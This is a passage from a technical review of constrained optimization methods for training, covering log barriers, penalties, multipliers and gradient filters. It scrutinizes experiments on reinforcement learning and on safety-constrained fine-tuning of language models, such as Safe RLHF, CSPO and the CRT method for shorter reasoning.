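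Tests with parts of the method removed support this reading. Without smoothing of the multiplier (γ = 0), the penalty-barrier method itself ended at a loss of 4.604 on CIFAR-100 and 2.117 on CIFAR-10. With smoothing but p tied to λ, the losses were 4.487 and 0.750. The low losses in the table required both smoothing and the adaptive rule for p.

The Helmholtz result also comes from a useless solution, a network that outputs zero everywhere and so meets the boundary condition exactly. We calculate that its loss is 6,684 on a 51-by-51 grid, which matches the 2,601 training points. If three of five runs ended there and two solved the equation, the mean loss would be 4,010 and the standard deviation 3,274, as reported for the penalty-barrier method. The augmented Lagrangian's mean of 5,347 and standard deviation of 2,674 fit one of five runs solving the equation. So the two methods probably differ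 by only one successful run.

The Burgers equation is the opposite case and gives the best evidence for constraints. The zero output solves this equation but misses the required starting values. On the same grid, it violates the constraint by 0.4901, the same amount as Adam with a fixed penalty. The penalty-barrier and augmented Lagrangian methods avoided this solution and satisfied the constraints.

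Three features of the experiments limit what we can conclude from the zeros in the table. Bosák and colleagues averaged each constraint over the seeds before computing the violation, so a method that exceeded the limit by 0.02 in half its runs and had 0.02 of slack in the other half would score zero. They also averaged over the last 5 epochs for classification and the last 50 for the equations, which hides violations at individual iterates. For the classification tasks, they chose the best of 360 settings for the penalty-barrier method but the best of 100 for the augmented Lagrangian. A larger share of the penalty-barrier settings reached a low loss, while a larger share of the augmented Lagrangian settings were feasible on those tasks.

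All the results are for training data. In an earlier version of the paper, Bosák and colleagues held out a fifth of the data for validation. On this held-out data, they could not find settings that kept the CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 constraints within 10% of the limit.

The number of constraints barely affected the running time. An epoch of the penalty-barrier method took 2.20 seconds with 100 constraints and 2.26 seconds with 9,900, compared with about 1.8 seconds for Adam with a fixed penalty.

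### Interior-point policy optimization

Reinforcement learning offers a more direct test of log barriers because researchers there have used them as a standard baseline. Interior-point policy optimization (IPO), a 2020 method, augments the reward objective with a logarithmic barrier on the expected cost.

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) compared IPO with ten other existing methods and the paper's own method on nine simulated robot tasks. In five tasks, robots earned reward for moving forward and incurred a cost for moving too fast. In the other four, they had to reach targets while avoiding unsafe areas. The average cost per episode had to stay at or below 25. The table gives the cost over the last 100 epochs, averaged over five seeds, leaving out extreme values.

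| Task | IPO | Multiplier (PPO-Lag) | PID multiplier | C-TRPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 26.6 | 24.3 | 25.3 | 18.0 | 24.5 |
| Humanoid | 30.4 | 25.5 | 26.4 | 15.9 | 18.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 23.8 | 24.6 | 24.2 | 15.3 | 15.5 |
| Hopper | 27.1 | 22.6 | 21.4 | 23.2 | 7.1 |
| Swimmer | 25.6 | 30.5 | 24.7 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| CarButton | 34.7 | 25.8 | 32.7 | 34.8 | 23.4 |
| CarGoal | 27.1 | 26.8 | 24.6 | 28.3 | 24.0 |
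| PointButton | 28.6 | 24.1 | 24.0 | 28.9 | 24.4 |
| PointGoal | 27.5 | 22.0 | 25.1 | 24.8 | 23.7 |

IPO ended above the limit in eight of nine tasks, and the plain multiplier method in four. The excess was larger than the reported 95% margin of error in six tasks for IPO and in one for the multiplier method. IPO also gained little reward from exceeding the limit. It earned about as much as the multiplier method on Ant, but on Hopper it earned 186 while the multiplier method earned 607.

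Exact theory predicts the opposite, since a settled barrier run should end with positive slack. Belouadah and colleagues do not investigate the cause, but earlier sections suggest several. A randomly initialized policy may start above the cost limit, where whatever replaces the logarithm may be too weak to bring it back. Finite steps and noisy cost estimates can also push a feasible policy over the limit.

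C-TRPO instead uses a barrier to shape the region in which each update can move, so that it contains only safe policies. It stayed below the limit in all five movement tasks but exceeded it in three of the four navigation tasks. Using a barrier to control step length therefore worked better here than adding one to the objective, but neither eliminated violations.

CSPO is a multiplier method with an extra correction during violations. It replaces λ with

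λ + αc/‖∇c‖²,

where α is between 0 and 1. This resembles the proportional term in PI control, with a strength that depends on how steep the constraint is. Where the constraint changes slowly, the correction is strong, and where it changes quickly, the correction is weaker to avoid overshooting. CSPO ended below the limit in all nine tasks.

CSPO still violated the limit during training. On the Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah tasks, it took an average of 2.3 to 4.2 epochs to recover from a violation where the constraint was flat and 5.3 to 7.5 epochs where it was steep. Belouadah and colleagues also chose a different α for each of the two kinds of task and ran the competing methods themselves, so the results are stronger evidence that IPO can fail than that CSPO is the best alternative.

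### From random weights to a pretrained model

These comparisons apply only partly to fine-tuning, because a relative cap makes the starting point strictly feasible and so removes the main reason for replacing the infinite barrier with a finite slope. None of the supervised comparisons above ran an unmodified log barrier from a strictly feasible start, so they do not test whether violations become abruptly more common as μ falls at a fixed step size. IPO's poor results do not answer this question either, since some of its runs may have started outside the limit.

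A short training run also limits how steep the barrier extension becomes. The segmentation schedule started its slope at 5 and raised it by 10% per epoch. Developers often fine-tune a language model for about three epochs, and on this schedule the slope in the third epoch would be only 6.05. Any cap with a multiplier above 6.05 would still be violated at the end, even if the run converged perfectly. A developer who wants to use the extension has to set the slope from an estimate of the multiplier and lower μ per step instead of per epoch.

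The findings about noise should carry over better to fine-tuning, because the noise depends on the minibatch size, not the initial weights. A fine-tuning run that measures safety on four prompts at a time has the same difficulty as a CIFAR-100 run with four images per class. Smoothing the multiplier helps and takes little extra computation.

A method can satisfy a constraint without learning the task. When training from random weights, it could satisfy a fairness limit by continuing to guess. Similarly, when fine-tuning under a cap on degradation relative to the reference model, it can leave that model unchanged, which gives zero degradation but no progress on the new task. A low violation rate is therefore evidence of a good method only if the task loss has also fallen.

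## Fine-tuning experiments that try to keep every iterate within the constraint

Two fine-tuning methods aim for feasibility at every step: the zeroth-order log-barrier method of Chen, Huang and colleagues, whose proofs an earlier section covered, and the gradient filter of Entesari and Fazlyab. Chen, Huang and colleagues report the slack at every iterate, but they train only eight weights. Entesari and Fazlyab train millions of weights and report only how the finished models behave. Other experiments use relaxed log barriers with ordinary gradients on large models, but allow violations during training.

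### A log barrier on eight weights

Chen, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with three billion weights, to make its answers more helpful while keeping their average harmlessness score above a threshold. Two existing scoring models rated each answer from 0 to 5. 256 simulated judges then turned each rating into noisy yes-or-no verdicts, which were the only feedback the training methods received.

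The experiment kept the network frozen and trained only eight numbers. These adjust the network's activity at four places, along one direction that separates safe from unsafe answers and another that separates more helpful from less helpful ones. When the directions came from the network's own weight matrices instead, adjusting the activity along them barely changed the scores. The experiment was therefore limited to a small space chosen partly with labeled safety data.

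The comparison was a primal-dual method with the same prompts, batch sizes and judges. Each method ran for 300 iterations with three random seeds, and a single run that optimized only helpfulness served as a reference. Helpfulness started at 2.39, and the table gives its average over the last 100 iterations.

| Method | Iterates with negative slack | Lowest slack | Helpfulness | Helpfulness of feasible iterates |
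|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log barrier | 0% | +0.025 | 2.74 | 2.74 |
| Primal-dual | 43.5% | −0.51 | 2.94 | 2.86 |
| Helpfulness only | 91.7% | −1.03 | 3.52 | not reported |

The slack estimates have a standard error of about 0.05, so the lowest barrier reading is only half a standard error above zero. Noise could explain such a low reading. The barrier runs started with a slack of 0.89 and settled near 0.17. If the true slack stayed at 0.17, the lowest of several hundred readings would be about three standard errors below it, or 0.02. The primal-dual violations are too large for noise to explain, since 31.3% of all iterates were more than two standard errors below zero.

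The point where the run settles roughly fits the theory. Between the start and that point, helpfulness rose by 0.35 while slack fell by 0.72, which suggests a multiplier of around 0.5. With the barrier weight of 0.05, an exact run would then keep a slack of about 0.1. The method instead divides by a lower confidence bound on the slack, 2.86 standard errors below the estimate, which can push the run up to 0.14 further inside the constraint.

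Most of the primal-dual violations came from oscillation, as the runs swung across the limit while the multiplier built up and decayed. Tiny violations could have produced the same multiplier. With a multiplier step size of 0.4, the accumulated-violation identity implies that reaching a multiplier of 0.5 requires a net violation of only about 1.3, or 0.004 per iteration. Chen, Huang and colleagues did not try PI control or a tighter threshold, either of which might have reduced the swings.

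A developer who needs only one feasible model at the end might still prefer the primal-dual method, because its feasible iterates were more helpful by 0.12.

### Measured constants, and what the theorem covers

The safety theorem requires certified smoothness constants, but Chen, Huang and colleagues only measured these constants and added a margin. They also computed the confidence bounds from the observed spread of the data instead of from the theorem's formulas.

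Two other conditions of the theorem fail by a wide margin. The slack error must be at most an eighth of the smallest slack. At a slack of 0.17, that limit is 0.021, but the confidence width was about 0.14. The allowed failure probabilities add up to 30 over the run, so, as in the artificial test, the theorem guarantees nothing about the run as a whole. The theorem did not predict the absence of violations, which is an experimental result about a cautious step rule.

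The evidence of feasibility is weaker for the altered copies of the model that the method creates to find its direction. The paper describes all of them as feasible, but each copy answered only one prompt, which is far too little to measure its slack. The measured average slack over the 512 copies in each iteration never fell significantly below zero, but individual copies could have been infeasible.

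The method also needs a lot of data and computing time. By our count, each iteration used about 524,000 verdicts and a full run used 157 million, more than any developer could collect from people. An iteration took about two minutes on one H100, a high-end data center chip, so tuning eight weights took around ten hours.

### Noise cost reward instead of safety

The best feasible reward in the small artificial problem with three constraints is known to be 5.31, so it is possible to measure how much reward is lost to caution. The starting policy had a reward of 3.87. Chen, Huang and colleagues ran both methods with ten seeds at two noise levels. The high-noise runs used a quarter as many comparisons per step and an eighth as many judges.

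| Method | Noise | Infeasible iterates | Lowest slack | Final reward below the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log barrier | low | 0% | +0.081 | 0.58 |
| Log barrier | high | 0% | +0.127 | 0.93 |
| Log barrier, twice the comparisons | low | 0% | +0.080 | 0.48 |
| Primal-dual | low | 66.6% | −0.118 | 0.08 |
| Primal-dual | high | 68.9% | −0.179 | 0.18 |

With more noise, the barrier runs stayed further from the limit and earned less reward. A plain log barrier with a fixed step size should instead cross the limit more often as noise increases. The barrier runs differed because they used confidence bounds, which widen as measurements get noisier and so shorten the steps.

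The low-noise runs ended 0.58 below the best reward, mostly because they had not reached the barrier solution. The stopping rule never triggered in 2,000 iterations. With three constraints and μ = 0.05, the exact barrier solution is at most 0.15 below the best reward, so the barrier term accounts for at most 0.15 of the loss. The runs achieved about 60% of the possible improvement, while the primal-dual method achieved 94%.

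With the primal-dual method, between 33% and 83% of the iterates were infeasible at every step size that Chen, Huang and colleagues tried. A more accurate gradient estimate reduced the infeasible share in the low-noise case only from 66.6% to 64.1%, because better gradients do not fix the multiplier's delayed response.

### Log barriers with ordinary gradients

With backpropagation, fine-tuning is not limited to a few weights. In *L3Ms*, Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model with seven billion weights, to follow instructions under several constraints. They used the relaxed barrier from the 2019 segmentation work, whose slope is μ/max(s, μ²), and lowered μ as training went on.

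To handle noise, they estimated the slack with a moving average over past minibatches before taking the reciprocal, as theory recommends. However, a moving average lags when the model changes quickly. They clipped the task and constraint gradients separately and flipped a coin at each step to decide which to use, so on about half of the steps no constraint gradient pushed the model away from the limit. The design enforces the constraints gradually over a run and does not try to keep every iterate within them.

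One set of experiments required the average answer length to fall within a given range. Without a constraint, answers averaged 121.6 tokens (word fragments). In all ten constrained runs, the average on held-out prompts was within the range, and the task loss was between 0.804 and 0.811, compared with 0.805 without a constraint.

The lengths fit barrier theory well. When the range was 100 to 125, the natural length of 121.6 was already allowed, but the final length was 111.7, close to the middle. In nine of the ten runs, the final length was closer to the middle of the range than to either end. The task loss hardly depends on length, so the multiplier is tiny and the barriers at the two ends balance near the middle unless μ is extremely small.

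In another set of experiments, the model had to reach minimum scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. It started with low scores on both, so most or all of these runs probably began below the minimums. Both the barrier method and a primal-dual method eventually met them. In the three settings where Dhillon and colleagues ran both methods, the barrier method gave a slightly lower task loss, for example 0.814 against 0.822. The primal-dual runs ended further above the minimums than necessary, which can happen when a multiplier builds up during a long initial violation.

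Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion with the same relaxed barrier in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*. Their method learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. It maximizes one kind of preference, such as helpfulness, while keeping another, such as harmlessness, above a threshold. They made 20 comparisons between a barrier version and a multiplier version, using five language models and four pairs of goals.

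The multiplier version scored higher on the main goal in 14 comparisons and lower in 4. On the constrained goal, it scored higher in 12 and lower in 7. Most differences were 0.03 or less, about the size of the variation between runs, so the multiplier version performed only slightly better.

These scores don't show whether either version respected a fixed limit, because the method regularly reset the threshold during training to a fraction of what a recent version of the model had achieved. Each reset restores some slack, which suits a barrier, but it also lets declines in performance accumulate. If the fraction were 0.9, ten resets could lower the threshold to 35% of its original value without any violation.

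Neither study reports the slack during training. We found no experiment that starts with a strictly feasible language model, trains millions of its weights with ordinary gradients and an unmodified log barrier, and records the slack at each iterate. The prediction that violations rise abruptly as μ falls at a fixed step size is therefore still untested on such models.

### A gradient filter instead of a barrier term

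Entesari and Fazlyab borrow an idea from control engineering called a control barrier function. Engineers use it to keep a robot or vehicle in a safe region by limiting how fast it may approach the edge. In fine-tuning, the slack measures the distance to the edge, and the condition for very small steps is

ds/dt ≥ −κs,

where κ is a positive number called the gain. The permitted speed of approach shrinks in proportion to the slack, so a continuous path never crosses the limit.

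At each step the method takes the ordinary training direction −∇f and checks whether it would use up slack too fast. If not, the direction stays as it is. Otherwise the method makes the smallest change that meets the condition:

d = −∇f − λ∇c, with λ = max(0, (−∇cᵀ∇f − κs)/‖∇c‖²).

A control barrier function works differently from a log barrier, despite the similar name. A log barrier changes the loss, pushes inward however large the slack is, and leaves a slack of μ/λ at the solution. The filter leaves the loss unchanged and acts only when a step would approach the limit too quickly. When the constraint is binding, a filtered run can therefore settle exactly on the limit, with the filter's λ equal to the true multiplier. This avoids the extra task loss that comes with leaving slack, but it leaves no margin for noise. The filter's correction does not divide by the slack, so it stays finite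 at the limit and still points inward beyond it.

*BarrierSteer* (2026) applies the same idea without changing a language model's weights. It learns a boundary between the model's safe and unsafe internal states, then steers those states toward the safe side while the model generates text.

### What the gain allows in one step

Training takes finite steps, and to first order a step of size η can reduce the slack from s to no less than (1 − ηκ)s. Entesari and Fazlyab set κ to 1/η, so a single step may use up all the slack. This is the fraction-to-the-boundary rule with the fraction set to 1 and no check of the new point. If a step uses up all the slack to first order and the constraint function curves upward along it, the new point violates the constraint. Setting κ to 0.1/η would leave at least 90% of the slack to first order.

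Larger errors in the measured slack can lead to fewer violations. In the running example, minimizing ½(θ − 2)² subject to θ ≤ 1, let η be 0.01 and κ be 100, and suppose the measured slack is s + e, where e is a random error. The next slack is then the larger of −e and roughly s − 0.01. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.001, the next slack is nearly always −e, so half of the settled iterates violate the constraint, though only by about 0.001. If the standard deviation is 0.05, only about 6% violate it, because an error that makes the slack look too small causes a large inward move, while an error in the other direction permits an outward move of just 0.01. With these larger errors, the typical slack is around 0.04.

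Larger measurement errors should therefore make the filter more conservative, as they also do with a quadratic penalty. Entesari and Fazlyab also describe a buffer that subtracts a fixed amount from the measured slack, but their listed settings don't include one.

### How much room the settings leave

The constraint in their experiments is a smoothed count of badly degraded safety examples. If the loss on an example has risen by Δ, the example contributes

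max(1 + 10(Δ − 0.1), 0),

which is 0 if the loss has not risen and 1 if it has risen by 0.1. The average contribution must not exceed 0.05. Every contribution is zero at the start, which gives the starting slack of 0.05 mentioned earlier. As long as the constraint holds, at most 5% of the examples can have worsened by more than 0.1.

No contribution is negative, so examples that improve cannot offset those that worsen. Random changes in the losses with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of only 0.0125 would use up the whole slack. Each loss is also a sum over all the tokens of an answer. The experiments used bfloat16, a compact number format in which values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If the model's output scores stay in that format, rounding alone could use up the slack after the first updates.

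The minibatches of ten safety examples add much more noise. Suppose one example in a hundred has worsened by 4 and the rest have not changed. The true average is 0.04, so the constraint holds with a slack of 0.01. About 90% of minibatches contain none of the worsened examples and have the full slack of 0.05. The other 10% violate the constraint by at least 0.35, and the filter responds with a large correction.

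The optimizer may have weakened the filter further. Entesari and Fazlyab list AdamW, a version of Adam, for all their training runs. Their condition holds for a step of exactly ηd, so if AdamW rescales each weight's update after the filter has chosen d, the actual step can approach the limit faster than the filter permits.

The paper's sensitivity test suggests that starting inside the limit mattered little. The test varied the tolerated rise, which is 0.1 in the formula above, on one model and task. With a tolerance of zero, every example contributes 1 at the start, so the reference model violates the constraint by 0.95. The final model gave harmful answers to 32.3% of the test prompts, compared with 32.0% at the standard setting. At a tolerance of 0.05, where the run starts with a violation of 0.45, the figure was 31.4%. If the method worked by keeping a feasible model feasible, it should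 have behaved quite differently in these cases. Much of the filter's success may come from the safety gradient it mixes in whenever a minibatch looks bad.

### Results on three models

Entesari and Fazlyab tested the filter on Qwen-3.5-4B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They first trained each model on 5,000 examples of safe answers to produce a reference model, then fine-tuned that model for 20 passes over 1,000 examples, half of which were deliberately harmful. The tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news by topic and solving school mathematics problems. They trained low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to a frozen network. We calculate that the adapters for the Llama model contain about 19 million weights.

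An automatic classifier judged the finished models' answers to 700 harmful prompts not used in training. The table shows the percentage of those answers judged harmful and the percentage of correct answers on the mathematics task. Results for the fine-tuned models are averages over three seeds. SafeGrad removes the part of the task gradient that conflicts with safety. AsFT penalizes updates that stray from a safety-related direction, and SafeLoRA corrects the update after training.

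| Model or method | Qwen 4B: harmful | Correct | Qwen 9B: harmful | Correct | Llama 8B: harmful | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.0 | 28.0 | 43.4 | 38.0 | 55.3 | 18.5 |
| Reference model | 35.0 | 17.0 | 54.6 | 25.0 | 78.6 | 17.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 63.7 | 63.3 | 68.1 | 30.0 | 89.4 | 35.5 |
| SafeGrad | 49.5 | 54.2 | 61.3 | 31.7 | 82.4 | 35.8 |
| AsFT | 34.8 | 13.8 | 52.9 | 23.5 | 79.6 | 20.5 |
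| SafeLoRA | 35.8 | 13.5 | 50.1 | 25.8 | 77.8 | 17.3 |
| Filter | 36.0 | 26.7 | 54.8 | 32.5 | 79.4 | 26.8 |

The filter kept the rate of harmful answers within about one percentage point of the reference model's for all three models, which also learned more mathematics than they did with AsFT or SafeLoRA. On the two classification tasks, the rate stayed just as close to the reference, and the models learned the tasks nearly as well as with plain fine-tuning or slightly better, except for a gap of about five points for Llama on news topics.

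But the reference level is a weak standard. The initial safety training had made Qwen-3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B more harmful by this measure. The filtered Qwen-3.5-9B gave more harmful answers than the original model and solved fewer mathematics problems. The Qwen-3.5-4B reference was safer than the original, but after fine-tuning, the filtered model still solved slightly fewer problems than the original.

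On Qwen-3.5-4B, Entesari and Fazlyab also varied the share of harmful training data from 5% to 50%. On the sentiment task, the share of harmful answers rose from 42.5% to 54.6% with plain fine-tuning, but only from 31.1% to 34.0% with the filter. On mathematics, with 5% harmful training data, 38.6% of the filtered models' answers were harmful, above the reference level of 35.0%.

### The primal-dual variant and a safer reference model

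The filter needs a separate gradient of the constraint at each step, which increased the time per step from 137 to 282 milliseconds. A primal-dual variant avoids most of this extra time by combining both gradients in one calculation. Entesari and Fazlyab compared the two methods on Qwen-3.5-4B.

| Task | Filter: harmful | Correct | Primal-dual: harmful | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 31.7 | 94.0 | 31.1 | 94.0 |
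| News topics | 32.4 | 93.0 | 34.6 | 93.5 |
| Mathematics | 30.3 | 14.0 | 38.0 | 15.5 |

The paper attributes the lower harm on two tasks to the filter's feasibility at every step. The only large difference is on mathematics, where both methods ended below the reference model's 17.0% and so failed to learn the task. The paper doesn't report how much the results of this comparison vary between seeds. It also doesn't report constraint values during training, so the results don't show that the filter kept more iterates feasible than the multiplier did.

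Entesari and Fazlyab also tested the filter on much safer reference models, which they produced with the first stage of another defense, Antibody. After that stage, Qwen-3.5-4B gave harmful answers to 20.4% of the prompts, Qwen-3.5-9B to 22.4% and Llama to 42.6%. This time the filter did not keep harmful answers at the reference level, and they rose by 12 to 22 percentage points in all nine combinations of model and task. The resulting models were still safer than those from Antibody's own fine-tuning stage on mathematics, but more harmful on the sentiment and news tasks.

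Entesari and Fazlyab suggest that the loss on their safety examples does not capture all of the added safety, which would mean that the constraint measured the wrong thing. They also suggest that the settings, which they had tuned for the other reference models, were too loose. The runs may also have broken the constraint, which would mean that the filter failed to enforce it. The reported harm scores are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

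## Fine-tuning experiments with penalties and multipliers

Most constrained fine-tuning of language models uses penalties or multipliers rather than barriers. Theory predicts that a multiplier that starts too low can rise only while the constraint is violated, and that it then tends to overshoot its correct value. It also predicts that a penalty with too small a weight will leave the constraint partly violated. Testing these predictions requires measuring the constraint during training, but most published experiments report only how the finished model behaves.

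### Safe RLHF

As far as Dai and colleagues know, Safe RLHF was the first method to combine constrained reinforcement learning with tuning on human feedback. They trained a reward model and a cost model on human judgments. The reward model rates how helpful an answer is, and the cost model gives harmful answers a positive score and harmless ones a negative score. They first required a cost of at most zero for every answer, but this was hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead.

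After three rounds of tuning with Safe RLHF, human labelers judged 2.45% of the answers harmful, down from 53.08%. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less favored helpfulness too much, and weights of 5 or more favored harmlessness too much. With GPT-4 as the judge, weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but less than Safe RLHF did. Since a multiplier that has settled acts as a fixed weight, the reason for this advantage is unclear. The best weight may lie between the tested values, or changing the multiplier during tuning may lead to a better solution. The comparison used finished models and did not measure constraint violations.

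The paper plots the multiplier and a moving average of the cost during the first round, before the team tightened the limit. The multiplier is smaller when the constraint holds, as theory predicts. But a moving average hides short violations, so the plot cannot show how many iterates exceeded the limit.

The multiplier's update also differs from the one in the earlier theory. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the procedure to multimodal models, gives it as

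ln λ ← ln λ + αλc(θ),

where α is a step size. For small steps, λ changes by about αλ²c(θ), so moving the multiplier from λ₀ to λ takes a net violation of about

(1/λ₀ − 1/λ)/α.

With α = 0.1 and λ₀ = 1, raising the multiplier to 10 takes a net violation of 9, while lowering it to 0.1 takes a net slack of 90. The plain update would reverse these two figures. This multiplier therefore rises quickly from 1 and falls slowly, which should keep a run inside the limit for longer after a violation. It never reaches zero, so the cost always has some influence. However, the method estimates c(θ) with a moving average, which delays the multiplier's response and should make the first overshoot larger.

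*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several later methods that changed the constraint or the way of solving it. HC-RLHF (2025) requires the constraint to hold with high confidence, RAD (2026) compares whole distributions instead of averages, and SafeDPO (2025) replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The paper's own method balances reward against cost while the model generates text, without changing its weights.

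### Can a fixed penalty certify safety?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that multiplier methods guarantee feasibility only on average over the iterates, and that averaging the weights of a large model is not possible. They therefore drop the multiplier and maximize

R(θ) − ρ max(0, c(θ)),

where R is the average reward and c is the average cost minus a threshold. This is the absolute-value penalty from the earlier theory. As they acknowledge, their constraint is still an average over prompts and answers, so it does not guarantee that any particular answer is safe.

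Their theorem states that the exact maximizer violates the constraint by at most ε if ρ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible size of a reward. The proof compares the maximizer θ̂ with the best feasible weights θ*. Since θ* incurs no penalty and θ̂ scores at least as well, any violation satisfies

c(θ̂) ≤ (R(θ̂) − R(θ*))/ρ.

If rewards can be negative, the difference on the right can be as large as 2R_max/ρ. The theorem therefore needs either twice the stated weight or the extra assumption that the best feasible reward is not negative.

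The "certifiable" claim does not hold in practice under this condition. Pandit and colleagues choose ρ by trial and do not use R_max. If rewards ranged from −10 to 10, certifying a violation of at most 0.01 would take a weight of 2,000. The largest weight in their comparison is 30, which would give a bound of 0.67. Their cost lies between 0 and 1 and their plots use a threshold of 0.5, so no violation there can exceed 0.5 and the bound rules out nothing. The guarantee also requires an exact maximizer, which neural network training cannot provide. Their objection to multipliers thus compares what a real multiplier algorithm guarantees with what an ideal penalty solution would achieve.

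The guarantee is sounder when the method only has to choose among finished answers, because a computer can find the highest penalized score exactly. For each of 80 prompts, Pandit and colleagues generated ten answers and picked the one with the highest penalized score. If at least one of the ten is safe and ρ is large enough, the chosen answer's cost exceeds the threshold by at most ε, though this guarantee applies only to the cost model's score. A human expert judged 76 of the 80 chosen answers safe, compared with 49 for Safe RLHF.

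The comparison of weights only partly fits the theory. When the multiplier varied between 3 and 10, many answers to jailbreak prompts (prompts that try to trick a model into giving harmful answers) remained unsafe. With a fixed weight of 30, all answers met the threshold, but many became less helpful. In a convex problem, the exact solution is the same for every weight above the true multiplier, so the lost helpfulness may come from the large inward jumps that finite steps cause at high weights. The test changed both the size of the weight and whether it varied, so it does not show that fixed weights are better.

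A more informative experiment combined each cost model with each training objective. Human evaluators judged the finished models' answers, and the table gives percentages.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Multiplier | 64.0 | 59.2 |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3 | 63.0 |
| New | Multiplier | 75.3 | 65.6 |
| New | Fixed penalty | 93.6 | 90.3 |

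Switching to the fixed penalty raised the share of safe answers by 6 points with the old cost model and by 18 with the new one. Switching to the new cost model raised it by 11 points without the fixed penalty and by 23 with it, so much of the improvement came from measuring harm differently. These scores do not measure how often either method crossed its limit during training. Theory predicts that a run with an absolute-value penalty will cross the limit repeatedly even after it settles, but these experiments did not test that.

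Pandit and colleagues attribute the old cost model's errors to its training on comparisons between answers. With k answers to a prompt, there are k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels, so they argue that the comparisons can push a harmless answer's score above zero. But Dai and colleagues' training loss counts the labels of both answers in every comparison, so the labels' influence grows as fast as that of the comparisons. In Pandit and colleagues' example, a very safe answer scores −0.9. If the labels count in every comparison, a slightly less safe answer scores −0.45, which is still below zero.

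In a test on 1,000 examples, the old cost model marked 422 of 466 safe answers as unsafe, while the new one made this mistake 22 times. The old model's accuracy was therefore 57.8%, far below the roughly 85% or more that Dai and colleagues reported for their cost models. The two teams may have converted scores into labels differently. Until this is known, it is unclear how much harm a violation of 0.1 on either scale represents.

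Limiting the range of a multiplier gives the same penalty. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) choose the worst multiplier from a bounded set. If that set runs from 0 to ρ, the largest value of λc(θ) is exactly ρ max(0, c(θ)). They tuned Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million weights, and tracked the combined objective f(θ) + λc(θ). This objective can fall even as the violation grows, so we cannot tell from it whether the model met its safety limit. Their convergence theorem requires an objective that is strongly concave in the multiplier, so it does not cover the ordinary constrained problem, which is linear in the multiplier.

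### Shorter reasoning without lower accuracy

Reasoning models write many intermediate steps before they answer. Shortening these steps saves computation but can cause mistakes. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought*, minimize reasoning length while keeping accuracy no more than ε below that of the reference model. This is a relative cap, so training starts with a slack of ε.

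Their method, CRT, is a switching method like the one described earlier. At each step, it compares the accuracy of the model and the reference model on the same minibatch. If the model has fallen too far behind, CRT updates it to raise accuracy. Otherwise, CRT updates it to shorten the reasoning. A second training stage improves accuracy while holding the length near its new level.

CRT corrects accuracy only after it falls below the limit by an additional tolerance, so theory predicts that accuracy in a settled run will hover slightly below the limit. The measured difference in accuracy between the two models is also noisy. Random sampling of answers alone can give it a standard error of about one percentage point, with 128 problems per minibatch, 16 answers per problem from each model and an accuracy of about 85%.

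The main comparison used a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model from DeepSeek. The table averages results over two sets of test problems, GSM8K and MATH500, which resemble the training problems.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 84.81 | 3,428 |
| Primal-dual | 82.28 | 2,461 |
| CRT, one stage | 84.52 | 2,550 |
| CRT, two stages | 85.35 | 2,499 |

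One-stage CRT is the fairest comparison for the primal-dual method. Both shortened the reasoning by similar amounts, but the primal-dual model's average accuracy ended 2.5 points below the reference model's, compared with 0.3 for CRT. Its accuracy fell by 5.2 points on GSM8K, a set of elementary word problems, and rose by 0.1 on the harder MATH500, an uneven loss that a limit on average accuracy cannot prevent.

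Theory predicts that a multiplier that rises too slowly would leave a shortfall like this one. But Wu and colleagues do not state ε, so the model may still have met the constraint. They report that a poorly tuned primal-dual method can oscillate or make updates that are too cautious, but they do not show the multiplier or the constraint during those runs. Their final scores therefore do not show whether the shortfall came from a slow multiplier, oscillation, or a failure to generalize to new problems.

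For CRT, they also tested checkpoints saved during training and found that accuracy largely held up as the reasoning became shorter. These results give a rough violation curve, though they miss whatever happened between checkpoints. CRT did not preserve accuracy on Qwen3-4B, a larger model. Accuracy fell on all six tests, from an average of 65.8% to 63.0%, while the average length fell from 2,473 to 1,361 tokens. Switching to accuracy steps when accuracy falls therefore does not guarantee that the finished model will match its reference on new problems.

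### Multipliers that repair steering vectors

In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) give the most detailed account of multipliers during training. They work with steering vectors, lists of numbers that developers add to a network's internal activity to change its behavior. A vector meant to make a model more self-aware, for example, can also make it more willing to answer harmful requests. Their method, CAST, removes one direction from the vector and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so θ here is only that direction.

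CAST searches for the direction whose removal best restores refusals of harmful requests, subject to two constraints. The repaired vector must have nearly the same intended effect as the original, and it must not make the model refuse more harmless requests than it does without steering. The table shows the average percentage of attacks that succeeded across seven kinds of attack and three steered behaviors.

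| Model | Without steering | Original vector | Repaired vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 2.3 |

For Qwen2.5-14B, Li and Kasneci plot both multipliers and both constraint violations, averaged over the three behaviors. The false-refusal constraint was violated at the start of training, but the violation shrank over the first 150 steps as the constraint's multiplier rose. The constraint on the intended effect was initially satisfied with slack, so its multiplier fell. As the search put more weight on safety, the slack disappeared, and the multiplier rose again until the constraint settled near its limit.

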